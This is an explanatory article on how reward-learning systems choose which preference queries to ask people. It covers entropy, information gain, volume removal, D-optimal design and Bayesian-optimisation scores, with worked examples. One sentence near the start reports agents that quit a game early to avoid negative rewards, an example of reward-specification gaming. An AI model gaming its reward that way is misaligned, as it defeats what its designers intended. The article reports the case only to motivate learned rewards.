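# Acquisition functions for reward-learning queries, and the role of uncertainty

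## What is a reward-learning query, and why not choose it at random?

A reward-learning query is a question that a machine-learning system asks a person to learn which behaviour that person values. Usually the system shows two examples, such as two short videos of a robot or two replies from a chatbot, and asks which is better. From many such answers, it builds a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good the person would judge any behaviour to be. A training algorithm then uses those predictions to improve the system. People answer slowly and their time costs money, while a computer can generate thousands of possible questions, so some rule has to decide which ones to ask. That rule, called the acquisition function, scores each candidate query, and the system asks the ones with the highest scores. Most acquisition functions base the score mainly on how uncertain the system is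 about the reward.

### Why learn a reward from answers at all

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It chooses actions according to a rule called a policy, and after each step it receives a number called the reward. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. For a board game, a designer can simply define the reward as one point for a win and nothing for a loss. But nobody knows how to write down a reward for most of what people want from machines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann,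 Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists, among other cases, agents that quit a game early to avoid the negative rewards they would have received by continuing.

A person could demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can perform it, which rules out steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Having a person score everything the machine does is also impractical, because reinforcement learning often needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, the person judges a small sample of the behavior and the model supplies the reward for the rest. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They compared clips rather than scoring them, because the researchers found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

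### The loop

Those experiments are history by now, but they show every part of the process at a scale that is easy to follow. The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without letting the learning system see the true reward. The process ran in a loop:

1. Produce behaviour. The current policy acts in the simulator or the game, which yields trajectories, that is, records of what the system observed and did.
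2. Form a candidate pool. The system cuts the trajectories into clips of 1 to 2 seconds and samples pairs of clips, ten times as many pairs as people will ever see.
3. Score the pool. Here the score was the disagreement among three reward models about which clip a person would prefer.
4. Ask. A person watches the highest-scoring pairs and picks the better clip of each, or declares a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared. An average answer took 3 to 5 seconds.
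5. Refit the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far (for the Atari games, to the latest 3,000).
6. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards, and go back to the first step.

In practice these steps ran in parallel, so the policy kept training while contractors answered queries. With about 700 labels from people, the simulated robots came close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results on the Atari games, which took 5,500 labels, were more mixed. The method matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level when people gave the answers. The method also taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time.

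Continuing to query throughout training is important. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, because the policy soon reached situations that the early clips hadn't shown. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

### From an answer to a reward

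An answer is a single choice, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two options. For a video clip, the reward is the sum over its moments. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the answers cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

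The training algorithm fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Suppose the model scores clip A one point above clip B, which gives A a 73% chance of being picked. If the person picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the algorithm pushes the two rewards towards each other. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is a random click, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and limits the predicted probability of any choice to 95%.

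A fitted model is one guess at the reward, but a handful of answers will be compatible with many other reward functions. A Bayesian method keeps track of all of them. It starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible reward function before anyone has answered. After each answer, it multiplies each reward function's probability by how likely that answer would be if that reward function were correct, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. The result is the posterior, which is the probability of each reward function given the answers so far.

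Suppose there are only two possible reward functions for a table-cleaning robot. Under the first, the owner cares about speed, and under the second, about not breaking the glasses. Each starts at 50% probability. The owner compares a fast, rough clip with a slow, careful one. The first reward function scores the fast clip one point higher than the slow one, and the second scores it one point lower. If the owner picks the fast clip, the posterior for "speed" rises from 50% to 73%, and a second answer of the same kind would raise it to 88%. If the query had instead shown the robot wiping the table in one clip and standing still in the other, and both reward functions scored wiping one point higher, the posterior would stay at 50% whichever clip the owner picked.

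### Two kinds of uncertainty

That last query is wasted, although its answer was not certain in advance. Under each reward function, there was a 27% chance that the owner would pick the idle robot, through inattention or whim. Being unsure of the answer is therefore different from being unsure of the reward. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, however much they study it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and in reward learning it is the randomness in a person's answer that would remain even if the system knew the reward function exactly. Someone who does not speak Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more information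 can remove, and in reward learning it is uncertainty about which reward function is right.

A predicted probability alone does not show whether the robot can learn from a query. Before the first answer, the table-cleaning robot gives the fast clip a 50% chance of winning against the careful one, because its two reward functions make opposite predictions. It would also give 50% to a pair of clips that both reward functions rate exactly equal, but it could learn nothing from comparing that pair.

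The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that what counts as irreducible depends on how the problem is set up, and that a richer description of the same cases can turn apparent noise into something learnable. For example, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips from Atari games were often easier to compare because they gave more context. Some of the apparent randomness in people's answers about one-second clips may arise because they can't see what is going on.

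### Why not ask at random

Random selection draws queries uniformly from the candidate pool. It requires no computation to score the candidates, and errors in the reward model can't affect which queries it picks. But many of the queries it picks are redundant. A thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs, of which 700 labels cover about one in seven hundred. Once the reward model has the basics right, it can already predict the answer for many of those pairs, as it can for the wiping robot against the idle one.

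The evidence that choosing queries helps came first from ordinary classification. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates the benefit with a toy problem, built to make the effect visible, in which a simple classifier must learn to separate two overlapping clusters totalling 400 points. Trained on 30 points drawn at random, the classifier was right about 70% of the time. Most of those points lay far from the boundary between the clusters and gave little information about where to draw it. With 30 points chosen because the classifier was least sure of them, it was right 90% of the time. The gap was smaller on a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, where accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with chosen posts and 73% with random ones.

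It is less obvious how far this carries over to reward learning, and Christiano and colleagues reported that their disagreement score did worse than random selection on some tasks. They estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. When a few hours of unskilled work are enough, a clever acquisition function can save only a few dollars. The case for using one is stronger when each answer needs an expert or takes minutes to give.

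### Where the idea comes from

Scoring a question before asking it is an old idea in statistics. Methods for designing experiments optimally existed before anyone gave them a Bayesian form, according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, but the line of work that leads to reward learning starts with Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Lindley used Shannon's measure of information to score how much an experiment would tell the experimenter, given what he already knew. His purpose was to gain knowledge about the world, not to make decisions; according to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Bernardo first justified the approach in terms of decisions in 1979. Lindley's work grew into the field of Bayesian experimental design. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe an adaptive form that follows the same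 loop as reward-learning queries. The experimenter chooses the experiment with the highest expected information, runs it, updates the probabilities, and chooses again. They judge that this usually works better than fixing every experiment in advance. Machine-learning researchers pursued the same aim under the name of active learning, in which a learner picks which examples to have labelled. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, then applied Lindley's criterion to pairwise preferences by showing that one can treat "which of these two is better?" as a classification problem over pairs.

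### What is different about learning a reward

In standard active learning, the pool is a fixed set of unlabelled examples, such as the newsgroup posts. In reward learning, the policy produces the behaviour that fills the candidate pool, and the answers change the policy, so each query affects which queries are possible later. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the learner influences the distribution of the data as well as choosing which data to label. Most systems form candidates by randomly pairing trajectories from training. Others generate behaviour specifically to ask about it, which can yield more informative queries.

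A classifier's goal is accurate labels, but a reward model is also a means to a good policy, and some errors in it do no harm. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The robot can take only four steps, and it can ask about any of the four foods on the map. Only two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears cannot affect the choice between them. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, while a method that tries to learn the whole reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

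An acquisition function for reward learning may therefore have to count more than uncertainty. Kaufmann and colleagues list six criteria:

- uncertainty: how unsure the system still is about the true reward function
- on-policy data: whether the behaviour comes from the policy as it now stands
- query simplicity: how easily a person can answer
- trajectory quality: how good the behaviours on show are
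- query diversity: how much the queries differ from one another
- query cost: how much time and computing it takes to produce the query

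## How does an acquisition function turn uncertainty into a ranking?

A system that is unsure about the reward maintains many possible reward functions, and each implies a prediction of how a person will answer a query. The acquisition function combines these predictions into a single score for the query, and the system ranks queries by their scores.

In practice, the system samples $n$ reward functions from the posterior. The Bradley-Terry model then gives $p_i$, the probability that the person would pick the first option if reward function $i$ were correct. When the reward model is a neural network, these predictions usually come from an ensemble. The average of the $p_i$, $\bar p$, is the system's overall forecast of the person's answer.

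A small example is enough to compare the common scores. Suppose four reward functions, w1 to w4, are equally likely, and the pool holds six queries. For each query, the table lists the probability that the first option wins under each reward function.

| Query | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
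| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.8675 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Query A could be the same clip shown twice. Both answers are equally likely under every reward function, so the answer carries no information. Query B is the best of the six because one answer nearly settles whether the right reward function is in the pair w1 and w2 or the pair w3 and w4. All the reward functions agree on query C, as they do when a robot wiping a table is compared with an idle one. In D, the predictions are evenly spaced and none is confident. In E, the first option is nearly certain to be chosen under three reward functions, but both options are equally likely under w4. Query F also splits the reward functions into two pairs, but they are different pairs from B's and the split is less sharp.

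### Scores that use only the average prediction

The simplest score is predictive entropy, which measures how hard the answer is to predict:

$$h(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

Entropy is measured in bits, with 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Query C, with an average of 0.95, scores 0.286 bits, while A, B, D and F all have an average of 0.5 and score 1 bit. Truong's *Model-Based Preference Optimization* lists two related methods. Margin sampling picks the query with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, and least-confidence sampling picks the query whose most likely answer has the lowest probability. With only two possible answers, all three methods produce the same ranking because each depends only on how close $\bar p$ is to 0.5.

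Volume removal comes from robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues wanted to learn how a person would like a car to drive. In this line of work, a reward function is a list of weights on features of the trajectory, such as speed or distance to other cars, and the hypothesis space is the set of all possible weight lists. After each answer, the system updates the probabilities of these weight lists. Before it rescales them, they add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed.

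If the person picks the first option, the mass that remains is $\bar p$, so the answer has removed $1-\bar p$. If the person picks the second, it has removed $\bar p$. The system can't choose the answer, so it scores the query by the smaller of the two:

$$\text{volume removal} = \min(\bar p,\; 1-\bar p)$$

For query E, an answer in favour of the second option would remove 0.8675 of the mass, but the more likely answer, in favour of the first, would remove only 0.1325, which is the query's score. The highest possible score is 0.5, when either answer would remove half the mass. Similarly, a good question in the game of twenty questions halves the remaining possibilities whether the answer is yes or no.

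Sadigh and colleagues synthesised pairs of trajectories instead of picking them from a fixed pool. Their method searched a continuous space of manoeuvres that obeyed the vehicle's dynamics for the pair that would remove the most volume. They proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs to converge. In driving simulations, it reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not synthesise them. They then tried it with real people.

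Both scores depend only on $\bar p$ and rise as $\bar p$ approaches one half. For a choice between two options, volume removal therefore ranks queries exactly as predictive entropy does. The score $\min(\bar p, 1-\bar p)$ is the same as the least-confidence score.

### Scores that measure disagreement

To tell query A from query B, a score has to look at how the individual predictions differ. The variance does this directly:

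$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

For query B, every prediction lies 0.45 from the average, so the variance is 0.45² = 0.2025. For A and C, the variance is zero. The disagreement score that Christiano and colleagues computed from their three reward models is also based on variance. Some systems instead use the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which ranks queries in the same order.

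A standard identity shows what the variance leaves out. Code the answer as 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise. Its total variance, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The term with $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and the other term is the epistemic uncertainty, or disagreement among the reward functions. In query B, the total of 0.25 is made up of 0.0475 noise and 0.2025 disagreement. In query A, all 0.25 is noise.

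Information gain makes the same kind of split but measures both parts in bits. By definition, it is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior from hearing the answer:

$$\text{information gain} = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[H(w \mid q)]$$

Here $w$ is the unknown reward function, $q$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy. Computing it in this form is laborious, because the system has to work out a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate query. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. It states that an answer changes the probability of a reward function by the ratio $P(q \mid w)/P(q)$, that is, by how much likelier the answer was under that reward function than on average. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over reward functions and answers, is the information gain. Splitting the logarithm into its two terms gives

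$$\text{information gain} = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(p_i)$$

This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. Calculating it takes only the $p_i$, which the system has already computed. The two forms agree, and query E is an example. The four reward functions start out equally likely, so the initial entropy is 2 bits. If the first option wins, which has probability 86.75%, the posterior barely changes and its entropy is 1.95 bits. If the second wins, the probability of w4 rises from 25% to 94% and the entropy drops to 0.40 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is 1.75 bits, so the gain is about 0.25 bits. With the shortcut, the entropy of the average prediction is 0.564 bits and the average entropy is 0.311 bits, which gives the same gain.

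Houlsby and colleagues named this score Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and machine-learning papers often call it BALD. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues interpret the two terms as the robot's uncertainty and the person's. The term $h(\bar p)$ is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The subtracted term is large when the person, whatever they want, would find the options about equally good. A query therefore scores well if the robot is unsure of the answer and the person isn't.

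The subtracted term has also been used on its own as an acquisition function, called average entropy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn against this because the average of the individual entropies measures the randomness in the person's answers and includes no epistemic uncertainty. Average entropy is easy to confuse with predictive entropy, but it is a worse acquisition function. Predictive entropy gives the useful query B the same score as the useless query A, while average entropy gives A the top score of 1 bit and B the lowest score in the pool, 0.286.

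The next table collects the scores of all six queries, with the average entropy included so that the subtraction is visible.

| Query | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Variance | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.286 | 0.2025 | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| C | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.846 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.154 |
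| E | 0.564 | 0.311 | 0.045 | 0.1325 | 0.254 |
| F | 1 | 0.722 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.278 |

Predictive entropy and volume removal tie A, B, D and F for first. A system using either score might as well pick among the four at random, and would waste about one pick in four. Variance and information gain both rank B first and F second, and give A and C zero.

Variance and information gain rank D and E differently. D is slightly better by variance (0.05 against 0.045), while E is much better by information gain (0.254 against 0.154). This is because a difference of a few percentage points has the same effect on variance wherever it occurs, whereas entropy changes fastest near certainty. No answer to D rules out any of the four reward functions. If the person chooses the first option, their probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The answer to E usually changes the probabilities little, but about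 one time in eight it makes it almost certain that w4 is right. Neither ranking is correct in general. If w4 describes a person who wants something quite different from everyone else, a small chance of finding that out may be worth more than a slight change in the probabilities.

The advantage of E also depends on the figure of 0.99 being accurate. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 0.99 becomes 0.941, and the information gain of E falls from 0.254 to 0.163 bits. The gain of D falls less, from 0.154 to 0.123 bits. A surprising answer to E is weaker evidence for w4 if it might have been a mistake. Using information gain therefore requires a reasonable model of how people make mistakes, because an overconfident model will inflate the scores of queries like E.

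### Scoring again after each answer

The ranking holds only until the next answer comes in. Suppose the system asks B and the person picks the first option. The probabilities of w1 and w2 rise to 47.5% each, and those of w3 and w4 fall to 2.5% each. The system then recomputes every score, now using weighted rather than plain averages. Asking B again would yield only 0.167 bits, because the answer is mostly predictable. F still yields 0.278 bits and moves to the top, since it separates w1 from w2. E drops to 0.050, just below D at 0.058, because w4 is now improbable. If the person had picked the second option, w4 would have been one of the two likely candidates, and E would have moved to the top with 0.282 bits, slightly above F.

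This procedure is greedy, meaning that at each step the system picks the best single query without considering later ones. Planning a whole series of queries would in principle be better, but Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this is intractable, because each query depends on the random answers to the ones before it.

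Theory gives some assurance that the greedy shortcut doesn't lose too much information. Information gain has diminishing returns, meaning that a query adds no more to a set of earlier queries than it would to part of that set. From this property, Bıyık and colleagues derived that a greedy sequence captures at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the information in the best possible sequence if it is allowed $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many queries. Guaranteeing 95% would take about three times as many. The result assumes a finite pool and ignores sampling error. It also rests on an older theorem about choosing a set, so it is less clear how well it covers a loop in which each choice depends on the answers so far. Sadigh and colleagues had given a similar guarantee for volume removal, but it concerns the volume removed, which is not the same as what the system learns.

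### The flaw in volume removal

Query A removes volume without teaching the system anything. Whichever option the person picks, each of the four reward functions loses exactly half its mass. The system then rescales the total to one, which returns the posterior to what it was before the query.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is no accident of one example. They worked with a version of the score that averages the removed volume over the possible answers instead of taking the minimum. For a query with $K$ options, let $\bar p_k$ be the average predicted probability that the person picks option $k$. Answer $k$ removes $1-\bar p_k$ of the mass and occurs with probability $\bar p_k$, so the score is

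$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k\,(1-\bar p_k) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k^{\,2}$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. The $\bar p_k$ sum to one. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then $K \times (1/K)^2 = 1/K$. No query can therefore score more than $1 - 1/K$.
2. Take a query that consists of $K$ copies of the same trajectory. The options have equal rewards under every reward function, so each has a probability of $1/K$.
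3. That query scores exactly $1 - 1/K$. It is a global optimum, and its information gain is zero.

With two options the ceiling is 0.5, and A and B both reach it. The averaged score comes to $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which puts pairs in the same order as the minimum does, so the flaw affects both versions. (The published proof takes the average over reward functions after squaring, while the form the algorithm computes squares the average. The ceiling is the same either way, but squaring first would give B only 0.095, which would place it far below A.)

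Yet volume removal had worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues say this was because the optimisers failed to find the optimum. The search space for synthesised trajectories is not convex, so it has many separate peaks. A search method that climbs from a starting point stops at the nearest peak, which may well be a pair of quite different trajectories with a useful answer, so a better optimiser could have made the method worse.

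The explanation fits a method that synthesises its queries. It is less reassuring for a system that scores every candidate in a finite pool and picks the highest, because an exhaustive search does not get stuck at a local maximum. If the pool contains nearly identical pairs, they will score at or near the top.

Offering a third answer, "about equal", stops a pair of identical clips from being the best possible query, but the pair still scores close to the maximum even though the system learns nothing from the answer. The maximum score with three answers is 2/3, which a query reaches only if all three are equally likely on average. Under the choice model and setting that Bıyık and colleagues used, a person shown two identical clips would answer "about equal" 46% of the time and pick each clip 27% of the time, which gives a score of 0.642.

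Their simulations suggest that the remaining weakness matters. They compared volume removal and information gain on four tasks: an abstract dynamical system, a driving task, a robot tossing objects into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task they randomly drew 100 true reward functions, generated 500,000 candidate queries and simulated the answers. They measured progress by the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. Information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" option, and real users found its queries easier to answer. The simulated users followed the same choice model that the algorithm assumed, which is the most favourable case for information gain. Even so, there is little reason to prefer volume removal, since both methods require the same order of computation.

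### D-optimal design

D-optimal design, an older statistical criterion, produces nearly the same ranking without a sample of reward functions. It uses a single best estimate of the reward and a matrix that records how much the answers so far have revealed about each feature.

The method applies when the reward is linear in a set of features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that fitting a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward is then ordinary logistic regression, with the differences in features between the two options as inputs. Write $x$ for the vector of differences and $p$ for the predicted probability that the first option wins. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of answers determines the weights, grows with each answer by $p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$. If $M$ is the matrix so far, a D-optimal rule picks the query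 that makes the determinant of the new matrix as large as possible. A standard result on determinants reduces this to a simple growth factor:

$$\frac{\det\!\big(M + p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}\big)}{\det M} = 1 + p(1-p)\,x^{\top}M^{-1}x$$

The determinant is what the D stands for. As it grows, the region of plausible weights around the estimate shrinks in volume.

Suppose the table-cleaning robot has one feature for speed and one for care with the glasses, and earlier answers have revealed four times as much about speed as about care, so that $M$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. If two clips differ by one unit in speed and are predicted to be a toss-up ($p = 0.5$), the growth factor is 1 + 0.25 × 1/4, or 1.0625. For a toss-up between clips that differ by one unit in care, the factor is 1.25, so the robot should ask about care. If the robot were already 95% sure which clip the owner prefers in the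 pair that differs in care, that pair's factor would drop to 1.0475.

In this formula, $x^{\top}M^{-1}x$ is the remaining uncertainty about the difference in reward between the options, and $p(1-p)$ is lower when the answer is more predictable. Two identical clips have $x = 0$ and a growth factor of exactly 1, so the rule avoids volume removal's problem of favoring identical options. The six queries in the tables have no D-optimal scores because the criterion requires the options' features as well as the predictions.

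D-optimal design approximates information gain by replacing the whole posterior with a Gaussian around one estimate. If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance $M^{-1}$, its entropy falls by half the logarithm of the growth factor, so the toss-up about care is worth about 0.16 bits and the one about speed about 0.04 bits. The approximation is weakest early on, when there have been few answers, because $p$ depends on the estimate, which may still be far off.

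The features in a linear reward can come from a neural network, so the linear form is less restrictive than it sounds. The reward model for a language model usually computes a long vector to represent the prompt and the response, then takes a weighted sum of its entries. For Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, Liu and colleagues report a vector length of 4,096. The matrix $M$ would then have nearly 17 million entries, which is large but manageable.

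### Scores that also seek high reward

None of the scores so far depend on whether the behaviour in a query is good. A pair of car crashes could have a high information gain if the reward functions differ on which crash is worse. Three other scores come from Bayesian optimisation, a set of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function with few measurements. These scores also favour behaviour that already looks promising.

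Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, compared them on robots. Their queries ask for a rating of one attempt at a task, not a choice between two. They argued that a comparison transmits only one bit, while psychological experiments have found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge a stimulus along one dimension. Ratings are noisy, so the researchers modelled the reward with a Gaussian process. For any attempt, this kind of model gives a predicted rating $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that grows with the distance from the attempts people have already rated. Let $f^*$ be the best result so far, $\xi$ a small margin, $z = (\mu - f^* - \xi)/\sigma$, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. The scores are:

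- Probability of improvement, $\Phi(z)$: the chance that the attempt is better than the best so far by at least the margin.
- Expected improvement, $(\mu - f^* - \xi)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z)$: the average size of the improvement, counting a failure to improve as zero.
- Upper confidence bound, $\mu + k\sigma$: an optimistic estimate of the rating, with a multiplier $k$ that grows slowly as ratings accumulate.

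Suppose the best rating so far is 900 and the margin is zero. A safe attempt has a predicted rating of 910 with a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one has a predicted rating of 850 with a standard deviation of 100. Probability of improvement favours the safe attempt, at 84% to 31%. Expected improvement favours the risky one, at 19.8 points to 10.8, because it could beat 900 by much more. The upper confidence bound with $k = 2$ also favours the risky attempt, at 1,050 to 930.

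Daniel and colleagues added a fourth method, GP-Hedge, which picks one of the three scores at random each time, with higher odds for scores whose past choices had high predicted ratings.

Standard Bayesian optimisation can measure the function at any point. A robot that is still learning cannot produce an arbitrary result on request, so Daniel and colleagues restricted the candidates to attempts the robot had already made. After each round of practice, the system finds the attempt with the highest score. If a person has already rated that attempt, the system requests no more ratings until the next round. Otherwise, if $\sigma$ divided by the estimated noise in the ratings is above a threshold $\lambda$, the robot repeats the attempt for the person to rate, the system refits the model, and the search starts again.

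The test task was a simulated arm with five joints reaching for a point. The policy had 100 parameters, and the true reward was 1,000 minus 100 times the distance to the target. A program stood in for the expert and added random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points to its ratings. Over ten runs for each setting, the upper confidence bound used many ratings, while probability of improvement used the fewest and ended with the lowest reward. Daniel and colleagues describe the differences in final reward as limited. They chose probability of improvement for their real robot because the acquisition functions differed much more in the number of ratings used than in final reward. Kaufmann and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that the upper confidence bound performs best, a stronger claim than the original text makes.

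The threshold had as much influence as the choice of score. Performance was stable up to $\lambda = 1.3$. Raising it to 1.5 halved the number of queries but moderately reduced reward, raising it to 2 made the results noticeably worse, and changing it by a factor of ten prevented the arm from learning the task. Stopping whenever the top-scoring attempt already had a rating also avoided many queries without worsening the final result. Both rules help decide whether to query at all, which a ranking alone cannot do.

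The comparison covers one simulated task and has no random baseline, so it shows how the three scores differ but not whether any of them beats random selection. The method also worked on a real robot hand, which learned to grasp a cardboard box filled with metal bars within 150 attempts in each of three trials. A person rated only 6, 12 and 27 of those attempts. In the trial with 27 ratings, a thumb joint failed partway through. The hand could no longer produce the grasps that had earned good ratings, so it began to try others. Because these were far from anything the person had rated, the model was highly uncertain about them, and the system requested ratings again until the hand found a new way to hold the box.

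*Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), a journal version of the work, added expected policy divergence, a score that ranks queries by how much the answer is likely to change the policy.

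## Why does uncertainty usually come first?

Expected policy divergence is unusual because it ranks queries by what the answer would change. Most published scores rank them by how unsure the system is, which makes uncertainty look like the dominant criterion. "Dominant" could mean any of three things:

- more methods use uncertainty than any other criterion
- a query can't be worth asking unless the system is uncertain about something the answer could reveal
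- uncertainty predicts better than any other criterion which queries will improve the system

Counting the methods is enough to check the claim about use, and a short proof establishes the claim about necessity. Testing the claim about prediction requires experiments.

### How many methods use it

Kaufmann and colleagues' table of query selection methods from 2014 to 2024 has 21 entries and marks which of six criteria each one considers. Nineteen entries use an uncertainty score, and the other two select at random. Trajectory quality is the next most common criterion with six entries, followed by on-policy data and query diversity with three each, query simplicity with two and query cost with one. Eight of the 19 use uncertainty alone.

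The uncertainty column is broad, though. It includes maximum regret and expected value of information, which both account for the consequences of an answer. It also includes average entropy, which measures noise in the person's answers, and methods that sample reward functions from the posterior without scoring queries at all. The table therefore shows that nearly every method uses uncertainty in some way, but not that nearly every method ranks queries by epistemic uncertainty. The survey cautiously describes uncertainty as "arguably one of the most important factors in active learning".

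The table also covers only research that set out to improve query selection. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues) says that current methods for ordinary language-model training pick prompts and responses uniformly from a dataset. Uncertainty is the usual criterion among researchers who choose queries deliberately, but many don't. For language models, Liu and colleagues name posterior variance, predictive entropy and information gain as the common scores, all of which measure some form of uncertainty.

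Uncertainty may be popular partly because a system can compute it from predictions it already has. Judging how easy a query is to answer requires a model of the person, and judging regret requires working out the best policy under many different reward functions.

### Why a query is worthless without it

Suppose that every reward function still in play, meaning every one with a posterior probability above zero, predicts the same probabilities for the possible answers to a query. The query is then worth nothing, for the following reasons:

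1. The system's overall forecast of the answer is the average of the individual forecasts. Since these are all the same, $P(q) = P(q \mid w)$ for every reward function $w$ and every answer $q$.
2. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each reward function by $P(q \mid w)/P(q)$, which is 1. Whatever the person answers, the posterior stays as it was.
3. The system chooses the plan with the highest expected value under the posterior. With the same posterior, the same plan is still the best.
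4. The expected value of information is the expected improvement in the chosen plan, so it is zero. The answer can't help indirectly either, because the system would choose all its later queries from the same posterior.

Queries A and C in the earlier example both meet the condition.

The relevant uncertainty is disagreement among plausible reward functions about the answer to a query. Variance and information gain are zero exactly when there is no such disagreement, so either score identifies the worthless queries. Predictive entropy is at least as large as information gain, so a value near zero rules a query out, but a high value doesn't show that the query is useful.

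The argument has two limits. The first is that the system's own beliefs determine which reward functions are "in play". If the true reward function isn't among the candidates, or if all the reward models in an ensemble make the same mistake, a person's answer to a query could expose the error even though every disagreement score gives that query zero. The proof shows only that the query is worthless given the system's beliefs.

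The second limit is that $w$ has to include everything the answer could give information about. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its owner is answering carefully or clicking at random. Comparing a wiping robot with an idle one reveals nothing about the reward, but a careful owner would nearly always pick the wiping robot, while a random clicker would pick it half the time, so the answer helps the robot decide how much to trust the owner's other answers. The proof still applies if each hypothesis combines a reward function with a level of care. Liu and colleagues describe methods of this kind, which give each annotator a reliability parameter and choose whom to ask as well as what to ask.

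### A ceiling on what an answer can be worth

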